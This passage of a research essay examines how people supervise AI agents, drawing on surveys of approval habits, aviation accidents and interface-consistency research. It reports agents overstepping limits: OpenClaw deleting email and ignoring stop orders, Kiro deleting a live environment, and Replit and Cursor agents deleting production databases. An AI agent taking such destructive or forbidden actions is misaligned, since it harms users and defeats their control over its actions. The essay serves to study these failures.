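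According to The Decoder, users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a harmful action isn't among the five reasons listed, so most interruptions don't seem to be about danger, though some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action. Even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

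Independent records give a similar interruption rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, about 69% of them from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. They pushed back in words about ten times as often, in another 45.7% of turns, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something had failed. The second figure is approximate because a language model labelled the turns.

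Supervising an agent by interrupting it works only if the user sees what it is doing in time to stop it. Learning to work this way wouldn't have helped the office manager with agent B, which could delete a folder of drafts before she looked up. It also wouldn't help with a message that an agent had already sent.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Logs don't show whether someone read a prompt before approving it, so researchers have also asked users directly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review, such as reading secret files, running destructive commands and using the internet. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secret or sensitive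 files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed agents' code weren't clearly more careful when approving agents' actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

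Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard of and how loosely they approved actions. Warning people that agents can be dangerous may therefore do little to change how they respond to approval prompts, although a survey can't show what a warning would do.

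Users look slightly more careful in the survey by Salerno and colleagues. Of the 107 people who answered its permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. These figures are consistent with Wu and colleagues' 64%, because someone can read most requests carefully and still be lax about one of the seven kinds of action.

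Users seem to become less careful with familiarity. Besides the third of respondents who had become less careful over time, Salerno and colleagues describe an interviewee who worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests looked alike. In the survey, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times. Deadlines also affect how careful people are. One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, he wouldn't read anything.

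About three-quarters of people (76.6%) also said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This caution could protect someone who switches agents, but only if she recognises a request as unexpected. If the office manager assumes that agent B's prompts are as trivial as agent A's, an ordinary-looking request to overwrite a file won't surprise her.

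Trust could carry over between agents more easily than close attention does, but the survey didn't ask whether trust in one agent extended to another. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approval as evidence of a preference, because people may click "allow" out of fatigue or haste. An agent that learned from such clicks to ask less often would make the effects of a bad habit permanent.

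Both surveys rely on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. Wu and colleagues removed suspect responses, keeping 203 of 583 submissions, but screening can't correct for poor memory. Approving an action without close review may also be sensible when the action is familiar and harmless.

### The first hour with an agent

People who are new to agents have different problems. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use OpenAI's Operator or Manus, a similar agent, for tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before, so they were switching from AI systems that mainly answer questions to ones that act.

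Some participants misunderstood what they were supposed to do. Operator had a "Take Over" control that let the user log in to a website and then hand the browser back. At least one participant thought it meant they had to make the slides themselves, and complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me." On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent needed the participant to act as an approver and handle a login, but the participant thought they had to take the role of operator and do the work.

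People also misread silence. Operator often froze without showing an error message, and many users didn't realise that anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website or their own computer's security settings. The office manager makes a related error when she takes agent B's silence to mean that it hasn't deleted anything yet.

Participants praised the agents' work even when tasks failed, but several were reluctant to hand over passwords or let an agent plan a trip alone. Shome and colleagues argue that the agents presumed users' trust before earning it. One participant trusted the agent less because it hadn't asked what kind of hotel room to look for.

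This wariness about accounts may protect users, and someone who has used another agent for months may have lost it. The study can't test that because it included no experienced users. It also had no comparison with chatbots, so it doesn't show which misunderstandings came from earlier chatbot use. Seven participants did the same task with both agents, but the published analysis compares how usable they found each one and doesn't examine whether using the first gave them wrong expectations of the second.

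### What a 5% habit costs

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a bookkeeper stops 5% of dangerous requests, like Anthropic's testers late in their sessions. She moves from an agent whose prompts include one dangerous request in 100 to an agent whose prompts include three in ten. The number of dangerous requests she approves is

prompts × share that are dangerous × (1 − share of dangerous requests she stops).

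The table compares her with a careful reader who spends 20 seconds on each prompt and stops 80% of dangerous requests. Both numbers are also invented.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 10 |
| Dangerous requests among them | 1 | 3 |
| Dangerous requests the bookkeeper approves | 0.95 | 2.85 |
| Dangerous requests the careful reader approves | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Extra dangerous approvals from the bookkeeper's habit | 0.75 | 2.25 |
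| Time the careful reader spends | 33 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Reading time per extra dangerous request stopped | 44 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

With the new agent, each prompt the bookkeeper approves by reflex is 30 times as likely to be dangerous. She used to stop 5% of dangerous requests. To approve no more of them in ten prompts than she used to approve in 100, she would have to stop 68%.

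Part of the increase comes from comparing three dangerous requests from the new agent with only one from the old agent. If the old agent did enough work to make three dangerous requests, it would send 300 prompts, and she would approve an average of 2.85 of the three, the same as with the new agent. But she could have avoided the harm more easily with the new agent, because reading its ten prompts takes less than four minutes. Reading 300 would take 100 minutes, and few people would keep that up. Her habit of approving prompts without reading them saved her a lot of tedious reading with the old agent, but now it saves almost none and exposes her to the same danger.

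The overall approval rate is also more useful for telling the two people apart with the new agent. If both approve every safe request, the bookkeeper approves 98.5% of the new agent's prompts and the careful reader approves 76%. With the old agent, their rates would be 99.95% and 99.2%, too close for an employer to distinguish them.

The example applies best to agents that ask the user to approve risky actions, such as Snowflake's CoCo. Claude Code's auto mode usually blocks such actions, but it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Because the prompts return after repeated blocks, the actions they ask about may well be riskier than usual. Users will also have had less recent practice at answering them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

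The calculation assumes that the bookkeeper still stops only 5% of dangerous requests after she switches, but she might notice that prompts have become rare and start reading them. Yan (2026) offers some evidence on this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study in which 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

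One group was asked to approve or refuse all 18 actions. For another group, a model let eight actions through and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven that overreached. Overreaching actions therefore made up 70% of the second group's prompts, compared with 39% of the first group's. But the first group approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions and the second approved 46.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For example, 35.3% of the first group and 36.4% of the second approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet.

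These people weren't noticeably more careful when prompts were fewer and riskier. However, they had no long-standing habit of approving prompts, and little time to form one over 18 actions. Some of the overreach was also mild enough to be welcome. For example, most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

A third group wrote rules in advance for actions such as spending money and deleting things. For each rule they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the agent then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 66.8% of the time. People may sincerely want an agent to ask even if they then approve most of its requests.

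### Following people from one agent to the next

These records and surveys suggest that as people use agents, they get into the habit of approving actions quickly or handing over more control. They don't show whether those habits transfer from one agent to another. Anthropic's records cover only its own products, so they don't show what users do when they switch to Codex. Wu and colleagues, like Salerno and colleagues, asked about agents in general.

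People who use several agents are common enough to study. Of the 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' sample, 91.1% used at least two agents and 73.8% used at least three, although these counts include chatbots used for coding.

The same survey provides suggestive evidence that some approval habits may depend more on the person than on the agent. Developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Someone who gives agents a lot of autonomy in most kinds of work may well do the same with a new agent. But most of the variation remained unexplained, and a general willingness to give agents autonomy isn't the same as a habit learned from one particular agent.

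A simple next step would be to ask developers to rate each agent they use instead of each activity. Baumann and colleagues' logs could provide a stronger test, because they cover eight widely used agents and don't depend on people's memories. If enough of those developers changed agents, researchers could check whether people who rarely interrupted the old agent interrupted the new one just as rarely.

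## Accident and incident reports from aircraft and AI agents

Usage logs don't record what people expected, but accident investigators often ask people what they thought a machine would do. In aviation, they can also check the answers against recordings. Their reports are therefore a good place to look for expectations carried over from earlier experience, if one checks the same three things in every case: whether the person had used another system or setting before, whether its limits differed from those of the system in the accident, and whether investigators named that experience as a cause.

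### How a Boeing 777 stopped controlling its speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 hit a seawall just short of the runway in San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the pilot flying had 9,684 hours of experience but only 33.5 on the Boeing 777. He was learning to fly it under an instructor after more than five years as a captain on the Airbus A320.

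The 777 has an autothrottle, which moves the levers that set engine power. In speed mode, it adds or cuts power to keep the plane at the speed the pilot has selected. In hold mode, its motors are off, so the levers stay where the pilot leaves them. Roger Cox, an investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that Boeing added hold mode so that pilots could adjust power by hand without first switching the autothrottle off.

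The aviation writer James Albright reproduces long extracts from the NTSB's report, which show how the plane ended up in hold mode within a few seconds:

1. The plane was too high, and the pilot wanted to descend faster. He had recently set 3,000 feet as the altitude to climb to if he had to abandon the landing.
2. At about 1,550 feet, he apparently selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the plane to the altitude the pilot has set. Since that was 3,000 feet, the plane started to climb and the levers moved forward.
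3. About three seconds later, he switched off the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle.
4. This override put the autothrottle into hold mode. The word "HOLD" appeared on the pilots' main displays, with a green box around it for ten seconds. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

The pilot believed the autothrottle would take over again when he let go of the levers. For the next 42 seconds, he could see little on the airspeed display to suggest he was wrong. The plane was still flying faster than he wanted, so a working autothrottle would also have kept the engines at idle. Then the speed fell past the 137 knots he had selected, to a low of 103. The plane hit the seawall 77 seconds after hold mode came on.

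Agent B's silence about the drafts tells the office manager just as little.

The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning off both flight directors, which show a pilot how to steer, and then turning one back on. With the autopilot off, this would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, but the instructor's flight director stayed on throughout. Boeing's 777 manuals didn't mention the effect. Pilots who followed the practice correctly could therefore have regained speed control without learning that they had lost it, and could have kept a false belief about hold mode through many safe landings.

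### What the Airbus had to do with it

The answer to the first two questions is yes. The pilot had flown the A320 for years, and its low-speed protection worked differently from the 777's. The A320's "alpha floor" automatically adds full power when the plane gets close to a stall, and he told investigators that he expected the 777 to do much the same at its minimum speed. The 777 has a similar feature, but it doesn't work in hold mode.

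The official answer to the third question is no. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists five contributing factors: complex automation that Boeing and Asiana had explained badly, poor communication between the pilots, too little training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue. The flying pilot's time on the A320 is not among these factors or in the probable cause. The executive summary of the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the loss of speed control to his "faulty mental model" of the 777's automation.

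Pilots with other backgrounds misunderstood the autothrottle too. The instructor had come to the 777 from the Boeing 767 and had over 3,200 hours on the 777, but he thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's 777 pilots since 2006 learned of the gap in protection only in 2012, when Boeing updated a manual. In 2010, a US government test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 was alarmed when a Boeing 787 failed to keep its speed in hold mode. The two planes' autothrottles work in essentially the same way, so he apparently hadn't known how the 777's behaved in that mode either.

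The accident pilot may have flown a plane with the 777's autothrottle logic before. According to AINonline's *Asiana 214*, Cox told the board that all Boeing's wide-body planes had used it since the early 1980s. If that includes the 747-400, which the pilot had flown as first officer, some of his earlier experience should have helped him. In that case, he had either forgotten how that plane's autothrottle behaved or never needed to know.

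His belief could still have come partly from the A320. Poor manuals left a gap in his knowledge, which he could plausibly have filled with what he knew of the A320. But he drew the comparison in an interview after the crash, when he was trying to make sense of what had happened, so it may not have been on his mind during the approach.

The NTSB's investigators did suggest one link to the A320, a habit rather than a belief. Pilots of a 777 trim it when they fly by hand so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. This pilot didn't trim after he switched off the autopilot, so he was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force at the normal approach speed. As the plane slowed, he had to pull harder, but the change was less noticeable than it would have been from zero. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that William Bramble of the NTSB thought the failure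 to trim might have come from flying the A320, which the pilot had not trimmed by hand.

The NTSB also thought he would most likely have trimmed better with more practice at flying the 777 by hand. Both explanations may be right, since people are more likely to fall back on an old habit when they have barely practiced the new routine. In a 2012 study that Bramble cited, 60% of pilots said they didn't feel fully comfortable with a new plane's automation until they had flown it on airline routes for about three months. The accident pilot had been flying the 777 on airline routes for three weeks.

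The case shows that an experienced person can hold a false belief about when automation will step in, and that nothing may correct it until it is too late. It is much weaker evidence that the belief came from the previous machine. Consistent with this, the NTSB recommended better autothrottle training for 777 pilots in general, not only for those who had switched from Airbus aircraft.

### The change that 737 pilots didn't know about

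The Boeing 737 MAX was supposed to be nearly the same as earlier 737s. Two MAX planes crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In both crashes, the sensor it was using gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

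Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep the MAX close to the older 737. If the two were similar enough, pilots could move to the MAX after a short computer course instead of training in a simulator. A US congressional investigation found in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived regulators about MCAS. Those regulators set the training requirements, and as a result, manuals and training materials for US airlines didn't explain MCAS. Lion Air's pilots had no guidance on it either.

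The Lion Air pilots had thousands of hours on 737s. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the electric trim system from pushing the nose down. An important difference was that this didn't work while MCAS was active. In their 2019 final report, Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors, which included missing guidance on MCAS and mistaken design assumptions about how crews would respond, but not the pilots' experience on older 737s.

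Boeing had assumed that crews would recognise a faulty MCAS as a "runaway stabiliser", a problem they already trained for, and would flip the same two switches to cut the power to the tail. A crew had done this on the same Lion Air plane the day before the crash, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. But the problem was hard to recognise because a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS paused when the pilots trimmed against it and started again about five seconds later.

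A pilot who pulled on the column to stop MCAS was responding sensibly and had no way of knowing that it would fail. This differs from an ordinary habit error like Norman's, who knew the right road to the fish shop but drove home instead. By the definitions used so far, the pilot's response was a mistake, but the missing information explains it better than the pilot's habits do. Someone who had learned to fly on the MAX from the same manuals would have known no more about MCAS than a 737 veteran did, so it is unclear whether earlier experience made anyone perform worse, which is what negative transfer requires.

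Knowing about MCAS wasn't always enough, either. Boeing told airlines about it after the first crash, and the Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor that moves the stabilizer on the tail. They then struggled to move the stabilizer by hand at high speed and eventually turned the power back on.

The closest match among AI agents is the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting, which sometimes let an automatic reviewer decide without telling the user. Blaming the user's old habits for an unwanted action under that setting would be unfair in the same way.

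### An instruction that worked on a small inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, said that OpenClaw, an open-source agent she controlled through chat messages, had deleted email against her instructions. She had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. Willison reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of what followed.

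At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what was going on. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, the last time in capital letters, while it kept running commands to clear out old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* describes another screenshot, in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all its processes.

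The same instruction had worked on what Yue called her "toy inbox". According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had done so for weeks, and the agent had gained her trust. Yue said the instruction was lost because her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a long conversation to make room for more.

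Yue had used the same agent with the same rule in another setting, but the two settings differed in how much the agent had to read. She gives that difference as the explanation, which is plausible, although no independent investigation has tested it. The agent later admitted to breaking her rule, but its admission is weak evidence of why it did so.

Her weeks of success were poor evidence about the real inbox. Suppose she had run the job 30 times without a problem. If the agent broke the rule with probability p each time, the chance of 30 clean runs would be

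(1 − p)³⁰.

The chance of 30 clean runs in a row stays above 5% for any failure rate p up to about 9.5%. Even if nothing had changed, 30 clean runs would have been compatible with one failure in every ten or eleven runs. If the failure happens only when a conversation grows too long, no number of tests on a small inbox could have revealed it.

Yue knew what the agent was allowed to do, because she had set the rule herself, and the agent broke it. But she seems to have expected the same product to follow a typed instruction as reliably on a large inbox as on a small one. She works in AI safety, so expertise in the field evidently doesn't always prevent this mistake.

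### The engineer's access and Amazon's agent

In December 2025, an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Kiro deleted the environment it was working on to rebuild it. This took an AWS service offline in mainland China for roughly 13 hours, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues recount in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but Kiro had inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it skip that step.

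Responding to a Financial Times report in February 2026, Amazon blamed the outage on user error rather than AI. It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool.

Amazon sells Kiro and has an obvious interest in that account, but it doesn't conflict with the facts Wang and colleagues give. People had set the permissions too broadly, and the agent then made a drastic choice within them. Amazon's argument seems weakest in treating the agent like any other tool. The access had been safe partly because engineers held it. An engineer would probably have known that colleagues expected to review a change like this, and might have hesitated to delete a live environment to fix a bug.

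The case offers little evidence about carry-over because the published accounts don't establish which agents the engineer had used before or whether the engineer expected Kiro to ask. If Kiro asks by default, someone used to that could easily have relied on it, and this would be the office manager's mistake on a much larger scale. But that is a guess, because the engineer's own account is missing.

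### Wrong expectations and agent overreach

These cases mix two different problems. A user may be wrong about what an agent is allowed to do without asking, even though the agent stays within its limits, or the user may understand the limits correctly but the agent exceeds them. Experience with another agent can cause only the first problem, although it may also make people too confident that an agent will respect its limits.

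| | The agent kept to its limits | The agent exceeded its limits |
|---|---|---|
| **The user understood the limits** | No surprise, though the user may still approve something harmful out of habit | Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had ordered a freeze on all changes |
| **The user misunderstood the limits** | The office manager expects agent B to ask before deleting drafts | A Cursor agent broke its instructions and deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, using an access token meant for managing web domains |

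In the PocketOS case, the token allowed far more than its purpose suggested, and the agent deleted the database and its backups in about nine seconds. Someone who understood what the token allowed might have withheld it, but that understanding would not have made the agent follow its instructions.

The table also depends on what counts as a limit. Replit's user had typed the freeze as an instruction. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs such a prohibition against its other instructions, whereas a technical boundary would stop it. By that standard, Replit's user and Yue both understood what they had told their agents but overestimated how reliably the agents would obey.

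Some incidents can't be classified from a report that records only the user's request and what the agent did. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the product's stated rule was to ask before buying, the agent overreached. If there was no such rule, the journalist had expected a question that nobody had promised.

Wang and colleagues' taxonomy is the most thorough attempt so far to classify such failures. It sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping types. One type, "boundary violation", covers 261 incidents (38%). It combines cases where users couldn't tell what an agent could access with cases where the agent did more than they had asked. The researchers first treated these separately, then merged them because in both the agent went beyond what users understood they had delegated.

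That choice hides the distinction that matters here, though it is sensible for studying how users get hurt. The 261 incidents therefore can't serve as a count of wrong expectations. The type also includes incidents in which image generators altered a photo in ways the user hadn't asked for, which have nothing to do with permission to act.

None of the 12 types concerns experience with a different agent. The closest is a form of dependency in which people stop supervising a system that has worked well. Its main example is a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his fatal trip, he used it for 37 minutes and had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. This suggests that trust can build up until warnings have little effect. But he was in the same kind of car throughout, so the case doesn't show that trust carries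 over from one system to another.

### Why cases can't give a rate

A detailed case can show that a chain of events is possible and how each step led to the next, but not how often the chain occurs, because nobody writes a report about the people who did the same thing and came to no harm.

The Asiana crew, for example, continued an approach that they should have abandoned at 500 feet. The NTSB noted that about 97% of unstable approaches continue to landing. Almost every report of a crash after an unstable approach will therefore describe a crew that continued, and the reports alone can't show how much continuing raises the risk. They also can't show how much earlier experience on other planes raises it, since nearly every 777 captain has that experience.

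Developers who use agents are in much the same position. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 91% of them had used at least two. If switching did no harm at all, about 91 of every 100 developers in incident reports would still have used another agent. To find an effect, one would have to compare the share in the reports with the share among all users. If 95 of 100 developers in the reports had used another agent, the risk for that group would be

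(95 ÷ 91) ÷ (5 ÷ 9) ≈ 1.9

times the risk for developers who had used only one. That would be a large effect, but in a set of 20 incidents it would amount to a difference of less than one person. Yan's 30 episodes, or the handful of cases here, could never detect it.

The databases are also far from complete. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents in the two databases alone. The databases also overlap little. One has 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other has 16, but only six appear in both. If the two had collected their cases independently, the total number of such incidents would be around 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or 53, and together they contain 30. The true number is probably higher, because both rely on press coverage and so tend to include the same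 prominent cases.

This estimate excludes incidents that the press didn't report. Incidents caused by wrong expectations may be especially likely to go unreported. An agent that breaks an explicit order makes a good news story, while a user who misread a setting has less to complain about and more reason to keep quiet. Wang and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about how common each failure is.

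The databases also omit details needed to investigate carry-over, such as how much autonomy the agent had and whether any approval step existed. Adding those details, as Wang and colleagues propose, would help separate overreach from misunderstanding. To identify carry-over, a report would also need to include which agents the person had used before and when they expected this one to ask for approval.

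The Asiana investigators also described the pilot's sequence of actions, with small variations, to four of the airline's instructors and asked what the autothrottle would do. Two gave the right answer, one gave a wrong answer and one didn't know. Four people are too few for a reliable estimate, but their answers showed that the pilot wasn't the only one confused. After an incident like Yue's, a developer could cheaply ask a few hundred users the same sort of question, including some who had switched from another agent and some who hadn't.

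## Consistent interfaces as a remedy

If people get into trouble because agents differ, an obvious remedy is to make agents more alike. Software makers have done this before, so someone who has learned how a dialogue box works in Excel doesn't have to learn it again in Word. But two agents can have identical windows and still differ in what they delete without asking, so how well the remedy works depends on what is made the same.

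### Four kinds of consistency

Agents can share an appearance (the layout, colours and buttons), a vocabulary (the names of modes and settings), default settings (the mode a new user starts in) or the meaning of a permission (which actions "ask first" covers). These can vary separately, so two agents might give "Manual" the same meaning but start new users in different modes.

| What the agents share | Errors it could prevent | Errors it leaves or adds |
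|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Fumbling for controls, or missing a prompt in an unfamiliar place | More mode errors and hasty approvals if the agents' permissions differ |
| Vocabulary | Picking the wrong mode because its name is unfamiliar | False beliefs, if the same word covers different actions |
| Default settings | Wrong expectations among people who never open the settings | Wrong expectations once a user or administrator changes the mode |
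| Meaning of a permission | Waiting for a question that the chosen setting doesn't require | Approving by reflex |

Agent B would have needed both the same meaning and the same default as agent A to protect the office manager's drafts. A setting that asks before every deletion doesn't help her if it is switched off. None of the four would have stopped her from approving the archive prompt by reflex. If agent B had asked about all 200 changes, as agent A does, she would have had 195 more prompts to click through.

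### The case for a standard

The best argument for a standard is that it protects people who aren't paying attention. The office manager waits for agent B to ask before it deletes files, which is a mistake only because agent B doesn't ask. If every agent asked, she would be right without having to read anything, and her months with agent A would help her, as Osgood's theory predicts.

A standard would also give people less to learn. Someone who uses four agents with five modes each has up to 20 definitions to remember, and any of them may change with the next update. If the agents shared the same five modes, she would have only five definitions to remember.

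There is less evidence that consistent interfaces help than one might expect. Satzinger and Olfman (1998), in *User Interface Consistency Across End-User Applications*, noted that guidelines for consistent interfaces were based on the assumption that people would transfer what they had learned, but that few studies had tested the effects of consistency, especially on people who use several applications.

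### Grudin's case against consistency

The interface researcher Jonathan Grudin argued against interface consistency in a 1989 technical report, "The Case Against User Interface Consistency". Norman (1989) reproduced Grudin's summary of the argument in *consistency*, a message to an online discussion group.

Grudin first argues that designers who want consistency still have to decide what to be consistent about. To abbreviate two dozen command names, for example, they could cut off the ends, drop the vowels or use a single letter for each. All three rules are consistent, and any of them could be the best, depending on what people use the commands for.

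He also argues that consistency can make a design worse. A proposed international standard would have put the plus, minus, multiplication and division keys across the top of the numeric keypad, in the order people learn them. But the keys people press most are generally zero, Enter and plus, and this layout would have put plus as far as possible from the other two. The usual layout puts plus just above Enter, where it is easier to reach.

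In Grudin's experience, the hardest arguments are with developers who want the interface to mirror the structure of the software even where users see things differently. He thought "be consistent" was a good rule of thumb only for designers who know little about users and their work.

The same is true of permissions. "Ask before every shell command" is a consistent rule that mirrors the software, but it treats listing a folder's contents the same as deleting the folder. The office manager cares whether she can get her files back. A single default for all agents could have the same problem as the keypad. Programmers can often undo an agent's edits by restoring a saved version, but nobody can recall a sent email, so a default that suits a coding agent could be too risky for an email agent.

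Uniformity may also limit how skilled people become. *Consistency vs. Multiplicity in Interface Design* describes experiments in which people who learned three interfaces did worse at first than people who learned one, but overtook them with extended use by choosing whichever interface suited the task. Someone whose agent gets a new default overnight doesn't have that choice.

Grudin's argument is a weaker case against standards in general than its title suggests. The keypad he prefers is also the more standard one, so people who move between keyboards get a layout that is both good and familiar. He mainly objects to choosing a design because it is consistent, before finding out whether it is good.

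Agents can resemble each other and still have different authority. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, asks the user by default before it uses an outside tool. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI's code, but *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that by default a second model decides instead of the user. Nobody appears to have tested whether people confuse the two agents.

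A supporter of standards would want both agents to follow the same rule for asking permission. Grudin would start from users' work and might well accept different rules for different jobs. Neither position justifies keeping the same look while the authority differs, which is roughly what Boeing did with the 737 MAX. If two agents must have different authority, they should probably look different when that difference matters, since people in Vance and colleagues' experiments paid more attention to warnings that didn't resemble routine notifications.

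### What hospitals measured

Hospitals are a natural place to look for evidence on consistent interfaces, because nurses may have to use several models of infusion pump, a machine that delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. An ideal study would give some wards a single model, leave others with a mixture and compare their errors. A search in December 2026 found no study that isolated the effect of using a single pump model, though one may well exist.

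Hospitals have measured the effect of a related remedy, standard drug concentrations. If every syringe of a drug has the same strength, the same pump rate delivers the same dose on every ward. For agents, the closest equivalent is giving a permission the same meaning in every agent, rather than making the agents' windows look alike.

The systematic review *The Effect of Standard Concentration Infusions on Medication Errors* (2025) reports fewer errors across five studies. In one, from 2005, Larsen and colleagues recorded 3.1 errors per 1,000 doses before the hospital standardized concentrations and 0.8 after. Tenfold dosing errors fell from 0.41 to 0.08 per 1,000. But the hospital had also introduced smart pumps with a modifiable drug library, and better labels. The review rated four of the five studies at critical risk of bias and the fifth at serious risk, partly because hospitals had made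 several changes at once.

Standard concentrations may also work because ready-made syringes save staff from calculating and mixing. This would help even a nurse who never changed wards, so it doesn't depend on carry-over. *Standardised concentrations of morphine infusions for nurse/patient-controlled analgesia use in children* describes a hospital that switched to ready-made syringes in all its clinical areas. Before the switch, 61.5% of individually prepared syringes were unacceptably far from the intended strength.

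*Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* reports that observers in 16 English hospital trusts found errors in 11.5% of 2,008 infusions. Both the errors and the local policies differed widely between trusts, but this variation doesn't show that nurses who move between trusts make more errors.

Errors in setting the pump itself may be too rare for a small study to detect a reduction. In a before-and-after study summarised in *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control*, Schnock (2018) found them in 0.5% of observations before an intervention and 0.6% after it. At that rate, researchers would need about 9,400 infusions in each group, compared with Schnock's roughly 1,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a single pump model halved such errors.

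The hospital evidence is therefore compatible with the idea that a shared meaning reduces errors, but it offers little support for it.

### Labels that software can read

Agents already have a shared set of risk labels. Many connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common technical standard. Since March 2025, tool makers have been able to label their tools as read-only or destructive, among other things. If a tool has no label, the agent is supposed to treat it as potentially destructive. In principle, every agent could use these labels to decide when to ask the user for approval.

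The standard's maintainers call the labels hints because a tool's maker can mark the tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Their blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) advises developers to rely on firmer controls for safety. It also reports that no agent software showed the labels in its approval prompts, so users don't directly benefit from the shared vocabulary.

Many tools have no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Tool makers seem to label everything or nothing, since 72 servers (programs that offer tools to agents) had labels on every tool and 122 had none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found at least one label on 74% of 98,291 tools, but a single publisher accounted for 45% of the tools. Without that publisher, the share was 52.8%. The labels also can't show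 whether a user can undo an action, which is what the office manager most needs to know.

Even a correct label usually doesn't affect whether an agent asks for approval. Yao and colleagues examined the code of 41 popular open-source programs for running or building agents. By default, seven asked before ordinary tool calls, whether or not the tool was labeled destructive, and 32 had no approval step. Qwen Code left the decision to a model. Only Codex's command-line version used the label to decide. The same deletion tool, with the same label, can therefore require approval in VS Code and run immediately in Cline, another coding agent.

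Some tool makers leave confirmation to the agent. One connector for mapping software skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", according to its instructions. Many clients don't, so its developers made much the same mistake as the office manager.

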